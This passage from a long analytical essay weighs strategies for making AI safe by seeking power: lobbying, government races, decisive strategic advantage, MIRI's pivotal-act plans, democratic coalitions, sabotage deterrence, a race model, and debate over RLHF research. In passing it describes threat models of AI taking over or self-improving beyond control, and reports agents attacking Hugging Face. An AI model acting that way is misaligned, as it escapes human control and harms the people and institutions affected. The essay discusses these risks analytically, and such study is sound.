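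Data centers were also the AI issue that voters heard most about, which fits the commenter's claim that prominence alone splits the parties. But that claim is too strong, because AI safety also had plenty of attention in 2026 and hadn't yet divided Congress in the same way. A third possibility is that an issue divides the parties when one of them becomes responsible for it. Trump championed data center construction, and Democrats campaigned against it.

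The same could happen to safety. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) explains that Public First has one super PAC for each party. But most of the prominent winners it backed are Democrats, and Anthropic has quarreled publicly with the White House. The commenter on Ngo's 2025 talk regretted that advocates had pressed their case before the public cared, because it made AI partisan too early. He endorsed a remark that the 2023 letter calling for a pause should have come out in the spring of 2026. But waiting would have had drawbacks, because the laws in California and New York came out of those early years, as did several of the politicians who now know the subject best.

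### Drawing governments into the race

Even a successful appeal to a government can go wrong. An advocate who wants a president to take AI seriously will say that it could become the most powerful technology in history. The president may accept that claim but disregard the advocate's warning about danger, and conclude that his country had better get the technology first.

In 1939 Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, and it helped to start the American program. Germany never came close to a bomb, but by then the American government had its own reasons to continue. In 1945 Szilard organized a petition against dropping an atomic bomb on Japan without warning, but he had almost no influence over the decision.

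There are similar signs with AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. That November a commission advising Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The essay may not have caused the recommendation, but Aschenbrenner and the commission drew the same conclusion from the same premise. Anthropic's February gift to Public First Action was meant both to promote safeguards and to "ensure America leads the AI race".

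Anthropic would say that the two belong together, because a country with a comfortable lead has room to slow down. Chip controls are meant to protect that lead, and some of the research behind them came from a Georgetown University center that Open Philanthropy had founded with $55 million. Several of the center's former staff worked in the White House when the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. The controls may well have slowed Chinese developers, but they also gave Beijing a strong reason to build its own chips and to see American talk of safety as part of a plan to stay ahead. Some writers go further and want democracies to form a coalition that seeks dominance.

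Defenders of working with governments reply that nobody else can bind a reckless company. xAI and Meta can ignore a rival's example, and the White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. Governments can also act quickly when they want to. PYMNTS reports that the American government had briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models over security concerns. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. The shutdown shows that the state can stop a frontier model, but also that advocates who ask for such a power don't get to choose its targets. Leicht describes the American approach as a licensing regime run by executive order, sometimes harsh and sometimes indifferent.

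Voters may be giving governments less reason to race. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". A president who wants to slow down might therefore lose less political support than he expects, though generals and intelligence agencies will still argue for speed.

How much harm a warning about AI can do depends on what the government already believes. In 2015 few senior officials thought about superintelligence, and convincing them of its power might have started a race years early. By 2026 the US and Chinese governments were already competing over it, so telling either of them that AI is powerful adds little to the race. Persuading them that neither could control it might slow the race down. Warnings about AI's power are now riskier in countries that have not yet joined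 the race.

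## Seeking decisive control

Founders, directors and lobbyists all need other people's cooperation, which OpenAI's board quickly lost in 2023. A group with enough power could make its own AI safe and prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one without needing that cooperation. In the break-even condition, such a plan has the largest possible Δ, because success might remove most of the risk at once. But it also gives every rival a reason to interfere, so a useful test of each version of the plan is to ask what rivals would have to believe for it to succeed peacefully.

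### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder dominate the whole world. The advantage required depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

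AI might give somebody this advantage because it could speed up its own development. Suppose one project is three months ahead of a rival on the same path. If their capabilities double every year, the leader is only about 19% more capable. If they double every week, because AI systems are doing the research that improves them, three months is 13 doublings and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable.

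Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could get so far ahead without a very sudden jump. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano commented that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. The team's output would have been about $10 trillion a year, or roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time. A thousandfold increase would have left the team smaller than the world's militaries.

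Another reader objected that a project could steal what it needed instead of producing it, and might need to control only a well-chosen fraction of the world economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let the company seize theirs. The American government's brief shutdown of two Anthropic models suggests he was right that governments have more power than companies, at least for now. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

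In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a leading AI project might gain decisive control even if progress is gradual. The usual objection is that other projects will always be close behind and will form coalitions against the leader. Kokotajlo replied that states have sometimes dominated others with a technological lead of a few decades, so if AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years could give the same advantage. The leader could protect its lead by keeping its discoveries secret, but the argument fails if secrets also leak ten times faster.

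According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is at the bottom of that range. They also hire one another's staff, so their secrets soon spread. With gradual progress, any one company is therefore unlikely to gain a decisive advantage today, but this would become more likely if AI research sped up and the leader stopped sharing its results.

Historical examples show that an advantage can be large without being decisive. Grace's readers discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. But the Spaniards had many local allies and brought diseases that killed much of the population. The readers disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by bombing Soviet cities. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much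 of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The United States never tried, and its monopoly on the bomb ended in 1949.

A surprise takeover could be peaceful only if rivals kept believing the leader's AI was ordinary until it was too late to respond. In 2014 this was at least imaginable, because few governments paid attention to the subject. It is much harder to imagine now that the United States and China are holding talks about superintelligence.

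### MIRI's plans

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under another name, to speed up AI. He soon decided that superintelligence would be dangerous unless somebody designed it very carefully, and MIRI then planned to do this first. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Yudkowsky thought an AI that improved itself might become far more capable within days or even hours. If so, a small team could win, because nobody else would have time to catch up.

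The team would have built a "Friendly AI" that kept the right goals while it rewrote itself. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that this AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought about it for longer, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. He wanted, in part, to give people no motive to fight over who programmed the first superintelligence. This was a serious attempt to make the plan acceptable to rivals, but those rivals would have had to believe that the procedure was fair and that a handful of people in California would get it right the first time.

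In 2026 Wei Dai and Ngo disagreed about how long this plan lasted. Ngo had praised the early community around MIRI for its intellectual clarity and criticized Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky for long-running mistakes about AGI. Wei Dai replied that for about as long as those mistakes had lasted, MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. He said that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

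Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Wei Dai had three pieces:

- MIRI had stated the plan around 2013.
- He could find no clear retraction until much later.
- Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push toward AGI.

Another commenter found this hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's remark that he did his "crying in 2015", which the commenter read as meaning he had lost hope by then. The remark doesn't settle much, since someone who has lost hope may keep trying. But Taylor's report is secondhand, and the lack of a retraction is weak evidence about what people at MIRI were doing.

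Wei Dai added that by 2016 MIRI had partly or wholly moved from seeking an AI that would look after humanity's whole future to seeking a limited system that could carry out one task. That task would be a pivotal act, a term that Pimpale credits to Yudkowsky for using powerful AI in a single action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. People could then take their time over everything else. The new plan required much less of the AI, because its makers would not have to give it a complete set of human values, but it required just as much trust in those makers. Writing in 2017 about the mindset such a project would need, Yudkowsky said that in practice this meant trusting him or Nate Soares.

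Ngo defended MIRI's plan mainly by arguing that it could fail without doing much damage. The plan's first step was to solve agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would think and make decisions. MIRI did not spend heavily on money and computing power for systems it didn't understand. If the theory had succeeded, everyone would have known more before anybody took the dangerous step. The theory stalled, and MIRI never trained a frontier model.

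That is an advantage over founding an AI company, which adds risk long before anyone knows whether the plan will work. But MIRI still added some risk. Its annual conference helped DeepMind's founders meet Peter Thiel, who became one of their first big investors.

At the end of 2020, MIRI said that its main research program had largely failed. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should agree to stop all large training runs and be willing to bomb a data center that broke the agreement. MIRI had once planned to act for the whole world itself, but in January 2024 it announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication, hoping for an international halt.

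### Why Yudkowsky thought nothing weaker would work

Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind pivotal acts in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which Andrew Critch quotes at length in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. In his view, if a careful group builds AGI and does nothing drastic with it, Facebook's researchers or an open-source project will build a dangerous one six months or a year later, and everybody will die anyway. The careful group therefore has to do something that stops all the others from building a dangerous one.

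The obvious hope is a "pivotal weak act", which an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky said that nobody had ever named one, and that there was no reason to expect one to exist. If a weak system could carry out such an act, people could probably do it already. They can't, because other people of similar ability oppose them. An AI that could overcome this opposition would have to think of things its makers could not, so its makers could not rely on its weakness for safety.

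His example of a strong enough act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train AI. He meant it to show how much power the job would take rather than as his actual plan. By contrast, he thought using GPT-4 to improve public debate would be nice but would not stop Facebook.

The argument is strong if the other developers are only months behind and nobody can persuade or compel them to stop. It is much weaker if governments can, because then the group doesn't need an AI that can defeat everyone.

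### Critch's case against the intention

Critch, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI, thought planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he considered plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force, for example by threatening them, hacking their computers, or sending tiny robots to destroy their chips. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AI companies to do this. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to agree.

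Such a group would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions would notice and stop cooperating. As the group grew, its members would know one another less well, and anyone who questioned the plan might look like a traitor. Critch also thought a chief executive should be nervous about employing people who are ready to break into other companies for the greater good, because one of them might take the AI out on a thumb drive and use it against the company. If the group got a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use the AI before anyone could intervene.

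The plan would also give competitors more reason to get to AGI first and less reason to spend time on safety. Staff who left would reveal the plan, and competitors would start to fear for their property and even their lives.

Critch accepted that AGI could cause extinction and that a safe first AGI would not protect the world if unsafe projects carried on. But he denied that the first group must therefore attack the others. He argued that a company approaching AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way. It can show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them, and the outsiders can then help to regulate everyone. Critch even wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AI companies to do it.

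Several commenters thought he had mistaken pessimism for faulty reasoning. One wrote that people who favor pivotal acts mostly believe nobody will manage to persuade the United Nations or any similar body, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suggested thinking of technical and political ability as substitutes. A group that could build a perfectly safe superintelligence in a basement would need no allies, and one that could persuade every government would not need a superintelligence, but any realistic plan needs some of both abilities.

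Critch's follow-up proposed a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies would each make part of the change. His example was an "AI immune system", combining a much more secure internet with a network of devices that would send out electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any such plan is, and that Critch's version sounded gentler only because it was vague.

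Yudkowsky was right about the example, but he didn't address one advantage of a process spread across many countries. Each government can see what it is agreeing to and can refuse, so rivals only have to believe that the others will accept the same controls. A pivotal act can succeed peacefully only if every developer and every nuclear-armed government either doesn't see it coming or believes that an AI able to destroy their chips will stop there. A government whose computers suddenly fail may well think a war has started.

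Events in 2026 support Critch on one point, since outsiders did take more interest after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and even AI companies asked governments for help. But those governments have so far produced only talks and a voluntary accord, which would not stop the developer that Yudkowsky worried about.

### A coalition of democracies

States have far more power than a research group, and some people want a coalition of them to take the lead. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, called this an "entente strategy", and offered it as his current guess at the best approach. He considered authoritarian rule backed by powerful AI "too terrible to contemplate". The plan works roughly as follows:

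1. Democracies secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.
2. They use the resulting lead, which may be temporary, to gain clear military superiority.
3. They offer the benefits of AI to any country that supports the coalition, so that more and more countries join.
4. The remaining adversaries find themselves isolated, and eventually do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

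Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He said it would be very difficult and take "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick".

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West pursued this strategy, China almost certainly would too, and both would cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race" because he thought people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Whichever side finished first, its machines would take over and both sides would lose.

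He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish an actual plan for controlling AGI. He said he wouldn't believe a company that claimed to have a secret one, because even a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner's AI were under control. This argument isn't quite conclusive, since a company might fear that its safety methods would also help rivals build stronger models. But two years later nobody has published a plan that most researchers accept, and Amodei himself now wants the industry to slow down so that alignment research can catch up.

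Tegmark preferred that each country develop "tool AI", which people can control. Each would refuse to approve AGI until its makers could give numerical safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines must. He thought the United States and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest. They could then coerce all other countries into following, so his alternative also ends with two very powerful states imposing their terms.

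One commenter thought the main disagreement was over which disaster is more likely. He guessed that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5–25%, and the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50–75%. How bad each disaster would be also matters. Suppose racing lowers the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by 30 percentage points and raises the chance of losing control of AI by 20. Racing is then worthwhile only if authoritarian rule would be at least two-thirds as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks that losing control means extinction, and that people may eventually overthrow a dictatorship, will probably conclude that racing isn't worthwhile.

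Even if the coalition could control its AI, the last step would depend on what its adversaries believe. China's leaders would have to believe that they could not catch up, and that the democracies would keep sharing the benefits once they no longer needed China's cooperation. The United States made a similar offer in 1946, when it proposed to give up its atomic bombs under international control. It wanted other countries to accept inspections first, and it would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb.

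Amodei compared his offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, the American program that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. The program won friends, but India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. Restricting shared advanced AI to peaceful uses would be at least as hard.

The coalition's own citizens might not trust it either. A writer in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, mocked Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and for handing more power to an American military that had just invaded another country. The objection points to a gap in the plan, though it doesn't show that Chinese dominance would be better. Whoever wins the next American election would inherit the coalition's military superiority. In his January 2026 essay *The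 Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether our political systems were mature enough to wield such power.

### Sabotage and first strikes

A country that expects to lose everything to a rival may fight while it still has a chance, even if the rival promises not to abuse its strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because nobody can hold the rival to its promise once it has become much stronger.

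Suppose China's leaders think that an American project has a 40% chance of gaining decisive control. Sabotaging it would halve that chance but carry a 10% risk of a war they consider equally bad. Sabotage would therefore remove 20 percentage points of risk and add 10, so they would go ahead. If they put the project's chance at only 10%, sabotage would remove five points and still add 10, so they would hold back. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why talk of a commanding lead can be dangerous even if nobody achieves one.

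In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would provoke its rivals to stop it. The rivals might first spy and covertly sabotage training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers. They hoped this threat would deter everyone from trying, much as the threat of retaliation has deterred nuclear war, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They warned that an American crash program to build AGI would be impossible to hide and would invite such a response from rivals.

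Deterrence of this kind works peacefully only if each side believes that it can tell when the other is getting close to superintelligence, and that its sabotage would succeed. Both beliefs are doubtful. Progress toward superintelligence is harder to recognize than a missile launch. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, even though METR's staff had seen much of the company's data. Foreign spies would usually know less, so their governments might attack too early or too late.

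Sabotage may also fail to delay a program for long, because developers can copy a model to other data centers. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons program in secret.

Some security scholars think the discussion is exaggerated. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares predictions that AGI will upset the balance of power and start desperate wars to religious prophecies about the end of the world. If governments are equally skeptical, they have no reason to strike first. But the American restrictions on chip sales show that at least one government already takes the prospect seriously enough to accept a long dispute over it.

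A leader could reduce its rivals' fear by letting them inspect its largest data centers. But inspectors who could confirm that nobody was trying to take control could also detect the start of an attempt, so a group that still hoped to take control alone would have to keep them out.

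## The objection that seeking power speeds up the race

A group that hopes to control AI alone will frighten its rivals, but a company with smaller ambitions may also push them to hurry. The objection has four premises:

1. Power over AI comes mostly from being near the frontier.
2. A group can get there only by making AI more capable.
3. Its rivals respond by going faster.
4. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe.

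If all four premises are true, seeking power adds danger from the start, even if the group never gains the power it wanted. Most of *a* in the break-even condition would then come from this danger. The first premise fits companies much better than campaigners, since a lobbyist can win votes for a law without training a model. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who found, fund or work for AI companies.

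People who seek power to make AI safe can speed up its development through technical progress, money or fear. Their company may discover methods that rivals later adopt and train staff that rivals later hire. Its success may attract investors who had ignored the field. Rivals may also hurry for fear of losing, even if they learn nothing from the company and investors stay away. The company can limit the first effect by keeping its research secret and the second by not releasing products, but its rivals might still hurry out of fear.

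### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how this fear affects caution. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, *c*, between 0 and µ (mu), then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. When µ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

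A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety:

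**s = µ / (e × n)**, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1

Suppose µ is 2, *e* is 1 and there are three teams, all completely safe. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won a third of the time anyway, and in those cases its risk of disaster is now one point higher, which lowers its chance of winning safely by a third of a point. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. The other teams reason the same way, and all three keep cutting until safety falls to two-thirds. The winner's AI then has a one in three chance of causing a disaster, which makes winning worth less, so another one-point cut would gain a team only a third of a point, the same as it would lose.

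With only two teams, each would win half the time. A team that cut safety precautions would lose as much as it gained, so neither would cut them and there would be no risk.

The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
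| 3 teams, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

More teams and more enmity usually mean more risk. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take chances.

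Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak may take risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close can take few precautions if it wants to stay ahead. This is a problem for proposals to have outside evaluators publish how fast each company is advancing. But the researchers acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to agree to slow down.

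### Adding a careful team

All the teams in the model are alike, so the paper doesn't consider what happens when an unusually careful team joins. The model can be extended to cover this. Suppose the new team always chooses complete safety and the others know it will, but nobody knows any team's capability. With µ at 2 and *e* at 1, the risks are roughly:

| Ordinary teams already racing | Risk if nobody joins | Risk if a careful team joins | Risk if another ordinary team joins |
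|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 18% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 60% |

The careful team never causes a disaster itself, but it reduces the other teams' chances of winning, so they have less to lose by cutting corners. When it joins two ordinary teams, those two lower their safety from 100% to about 77%, and one of them still wins more than three-quarters of the time.

If the careful team replaces one of three ordinary teams instead, the risk falls from 33% to 18%. So the same team can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether it replaces another team or adds one to the race. In a crowded race, its arrival makes little difference either way.

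The calculation is unfair to founders in some respects. It assumes extreme enmity, and it assumes that a careful company can't persuade its rivals to be careful, which Anthropic's founders hoped to do. If *e* were two-thirds or less, three ordinary teams would all choose complete safety, and adding the careful team to the original two would do no harm. But OpenAI and Anthropic both began partly because their founders distrusted an existing developer, so enmity was probably not low. The calculation also favors founders in other respects, because no team in the model learns from another or attracts new money.

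### Grace's thin ice

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, argued in a 2023 article for Time that AI may not be an arms race at all. In a classic arms race, two countries spend heavily on weapons without either getting ahead, but each would lose if it stopped alone. Still, either country could in theory win. With AI, she pointed out, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case a country would lose by rushing.

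She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully. But one person thinks Bob might sprint, and that she could sprint more carefully than he would.

Suppose her sprint has a 20% chance of breaking the ice, Bob's has a 30% chance, and Bob is 50% likely to sprint. If she walks, the risk that the ice breaks is 15%. If she sprints, it rises to 32%, because she adds her own risk to his. Even if Bob gave up when he saw her sprint, the risk would be 20%. Her sprint would make everyone safer only if it stopped Bob and he was more than two-thirds likely to sprint otherwise.

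In the race model, only the winner's caution matters, so a careful winner protects everyone from careless losers, whereas every sprinter on the ice adds to the danger. The race model fits AI better if the first powerful system prevents later ones from doing harm, or settles the future in some other way. If each company's systems can cause a catastrophe on their own, the ice is the better comparison, and being more careful than a rival is a poor reason to compete.

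Grace also listed things that the simple arms race leaves out:

- how much safety people gain by slowing down;
- how far one developer's safety work protects everyone;
- whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster;
- how much the danger rises when more developers speed up;
- how others respond.

People can also talk to one another, make commitments and lobby for rules. She added that researchers and investors who want fame or money may care a lot whether Meta beats Microsoft, while most other people may hardly care. In the race model's terms, the people who choose how fast to go may have much higher enmity than the people who share the risk.

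Her argument doesn't show that walking is safe. If some of the crowd can't see that the ice is thin, they will run whatever she does. But her argument does put the burden on anyone who wants to run to explain how running will make the others slow down.

### How safety researchers helped to build chatbots

Ngo's *What just happened?* gives the most detailed history of how safety-minded people sped up AI. He draws on his years at DeepMind and OpenAI, on conversations with colleagues, and on books by the journalists Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby.

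**OpenAI.** Around 2018, several researchers had ideas for using AI to help people supervise AI systems too capable for them to check alone. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others began with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first used it to train simulated agents to do simple things, such as a backflip, and later applied it to language models.

Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on the first GPT model, but Ngo credits Dario Amodei with the push to build the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei argued that safety research needed stronger models, and told Hao in 2019 that he wanted one that could have a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving recalled that the team had struggled to get models to follow instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. As Ngo understands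 it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company.

In 2021 another OpenAI researcher, John Schulman, was working on WebGPT, which let a model search the internet. He told colleagues that models might be more honest if they could look things up, and several people who cared about alignment joined him. One of OpenAI's reinforcement learning researchers later commented on Ngo's post that at the time he had argued this was a bad reason. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

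DeepMind's leaders expected AGI to come from agents that learned in simulated worlds. They thought language alone was too cut off from the physical world, and they paid little attention to the first GPT models. Irving changed this when he moved there from OpenAI. According to Mallaby, he couldn't tell his new colleagues that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, but he urged them to catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, but Ngo says it was also important for Google's later Gemini models. Demis Hassabis had doubted that RLHF would work, but said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

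Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, was about training a general language assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing such an assistant to have something to align. The paper partly supports him, since Anthropic wrote in it that researchers had lacked highly capable, general-purpose AI to study and that language models now removed this excuse. But the experiments were modest, and consisted largely of prompting a language model to act as an assistant and training models to predict which answers people prefer. Anthropic's next paper on the subject, in 2022, is better evidence for Ngo's objection. Anthropic trained an assistant with human feedback and reported that this improved the model's performance on almost all of the standard language tests.

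All three effects described earlier appear in this history. RLHF made language models easier to use, Irving's move made DeepMind afraid of falling behind, and ChatGPT brought in many billions of dollars.

Ngo also notes that people who called language models a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning then pioneered RLHF, and infers that they were insincere. This inference is less convincing than the history. Someone could sensibly worry about an agent that learns everything by trial and error in a simulated world, but worry much less about using human ratings to adjust a model that has already learned from text.

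He originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws. He had to withdraw that claim after readers replied that OpenAI had waited about six months to publish the paper, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publication. Anyone relying on the public record could make the same mistake, because researchers rarely announce what they decided to delay.

### Christiano's defense

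Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he still stood behind his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He agreed that RLHF research isn't automatically good and has to address real alignment problems. But he didn't think RLHF had mattered much commercially. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to imitate good conversations instead.

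Ngo's main evidence against this is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo says the larger model had already learned to imitate good answers. If so, RLHF would have improved the answers more than making the model over 100 times larger did.

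But Ngo has the baseline wrong, because the InstructGPT paper's claim about the 1.3-billion-parameter model is a comparison with the original GPT-3, which had no such training. The confusion may come from a chart in the paper in which every model is compared with a 175-billion-parameter model trained to imitate good answers. The small model had learned from both imitation and RLHF, so its win over the original GPT-3 doesn't show how much each contributed. The paper did find that RLHF improved on imitation alone. Christiano was therefore probably wrong if he meant that RLHF added nothing, but the evidence doesn't show that ChatGPT would have failed without it.

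Another reason for caution, suggested by METR founder Beth Barnes, is that OpenAI had trained the model to please the people who judged it. The paper reports that people who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, which partly addresses this concern.

A separate defense is that others would have used RLHF anyway. According to a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and would "pretty obviously" have used RLHF or something equally good. That may clear Christiano of much of the blame for ChatGPT, but it is a weaker defense of safety-minded researchers as a group, because Schulman had also worked on safety and used it to explain his projects.

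Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise advanced AI, gave the fullest reply to Ngo. He accepted that many alignment projects had made AI more valuable and so attracted investment. He thought this was basically inevitable, because a model that misunderstands or misleads its users is both a safety problem and a bad product. He also defended starting with simple methods, arguing that if researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate between AI systems, they couldn't have known whether a good result came from the debate or just from the human ratings.

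Marks mainly complained that Ngo had counted the harm but not the benefit. Today's models could cause a lot more damage than they do, and they often reason in ordinary language that people can monitor. Marks thought earlier safety work probably deserved some of the credit. Ngo agreed that much had gone better than expected but attributed most of it to luck.

Even Yudkowsky had praised some of OpenAI's work on human feedback at the time. He liked a paper on training models to write summaries because it measured how the method breaks down when developers push it too far. When a reader pointed this out, Ngo said it moved him somewhat toward thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

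### The overhang argument

Some people defended speeding up AI because it might prevent a more dangerous jump later. They worried that, with an overhang of unused computing power and money, a sudden discovery could make AI far more capable within months.

Christiano used this argument for language models and for RLHF. He wrote that if people avoided RLHF, they would underestimate AI for longer, then realize their mistake and invest all at once. He also said it would be much better if the training run that produced transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. A company that has just succeeded with $1 billion can quickly raise ten times as much and train something far more powerful, but going from $10 billion to $100 billion is much harder.

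According to this argument, dangerous AI will arrive sooner, but progress will be slower once AI is close to being dangerous, when safety research and political action may achieve the most. Losing three years before AI looks dangerous could be worth it if people gained one year afterwards.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo makes four replies:

- Work done earlier usually lets people do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually speed up its own development, so an early push would compound.
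- People assumed that something else would limit progress, but safety advocates kept finding reasons to speed up the other things too. Some worked to get visas for AI researchers, and others have considered starting a Europe-wide AI project.
- Hardware was supposed to be the hardest limit to move, but investment in AI accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.
- Many of the same people now think AI could improve itself very quickly through better software alone. In that case, all the chips that the boom paid for could make the jump larger.

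Altman had also told people at OpenAI that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang. Ngo stopped believing this was Altman's real reason when he heard about Altman's plans to raise huge sums for new chip factories.

Defenders of the argument have a good answer to the point about software. Even if AI improves itself through software alone, it will do so more slowly with fewer chips, and fewer chips will exist if this happens earlier. The strength of this answer depends on how much the supply of chips grows in response to earlier progress.

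Suppose the world's computing power for AI would double every two years without a boom. If researchers reach some dangerous capability four years early, they have a quarter of the computing power they would have had on the original schedule, so the jump should be slower. But if their success quadruples the computing power that companies have built by then, they have as much as they would have had on the original schedule and four fewer years to prepare. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger for quiet improvements than for a product that sets off a boom. Marks, who defended most of Christiano's other reasoning, agreed that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

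### Holding back Claude

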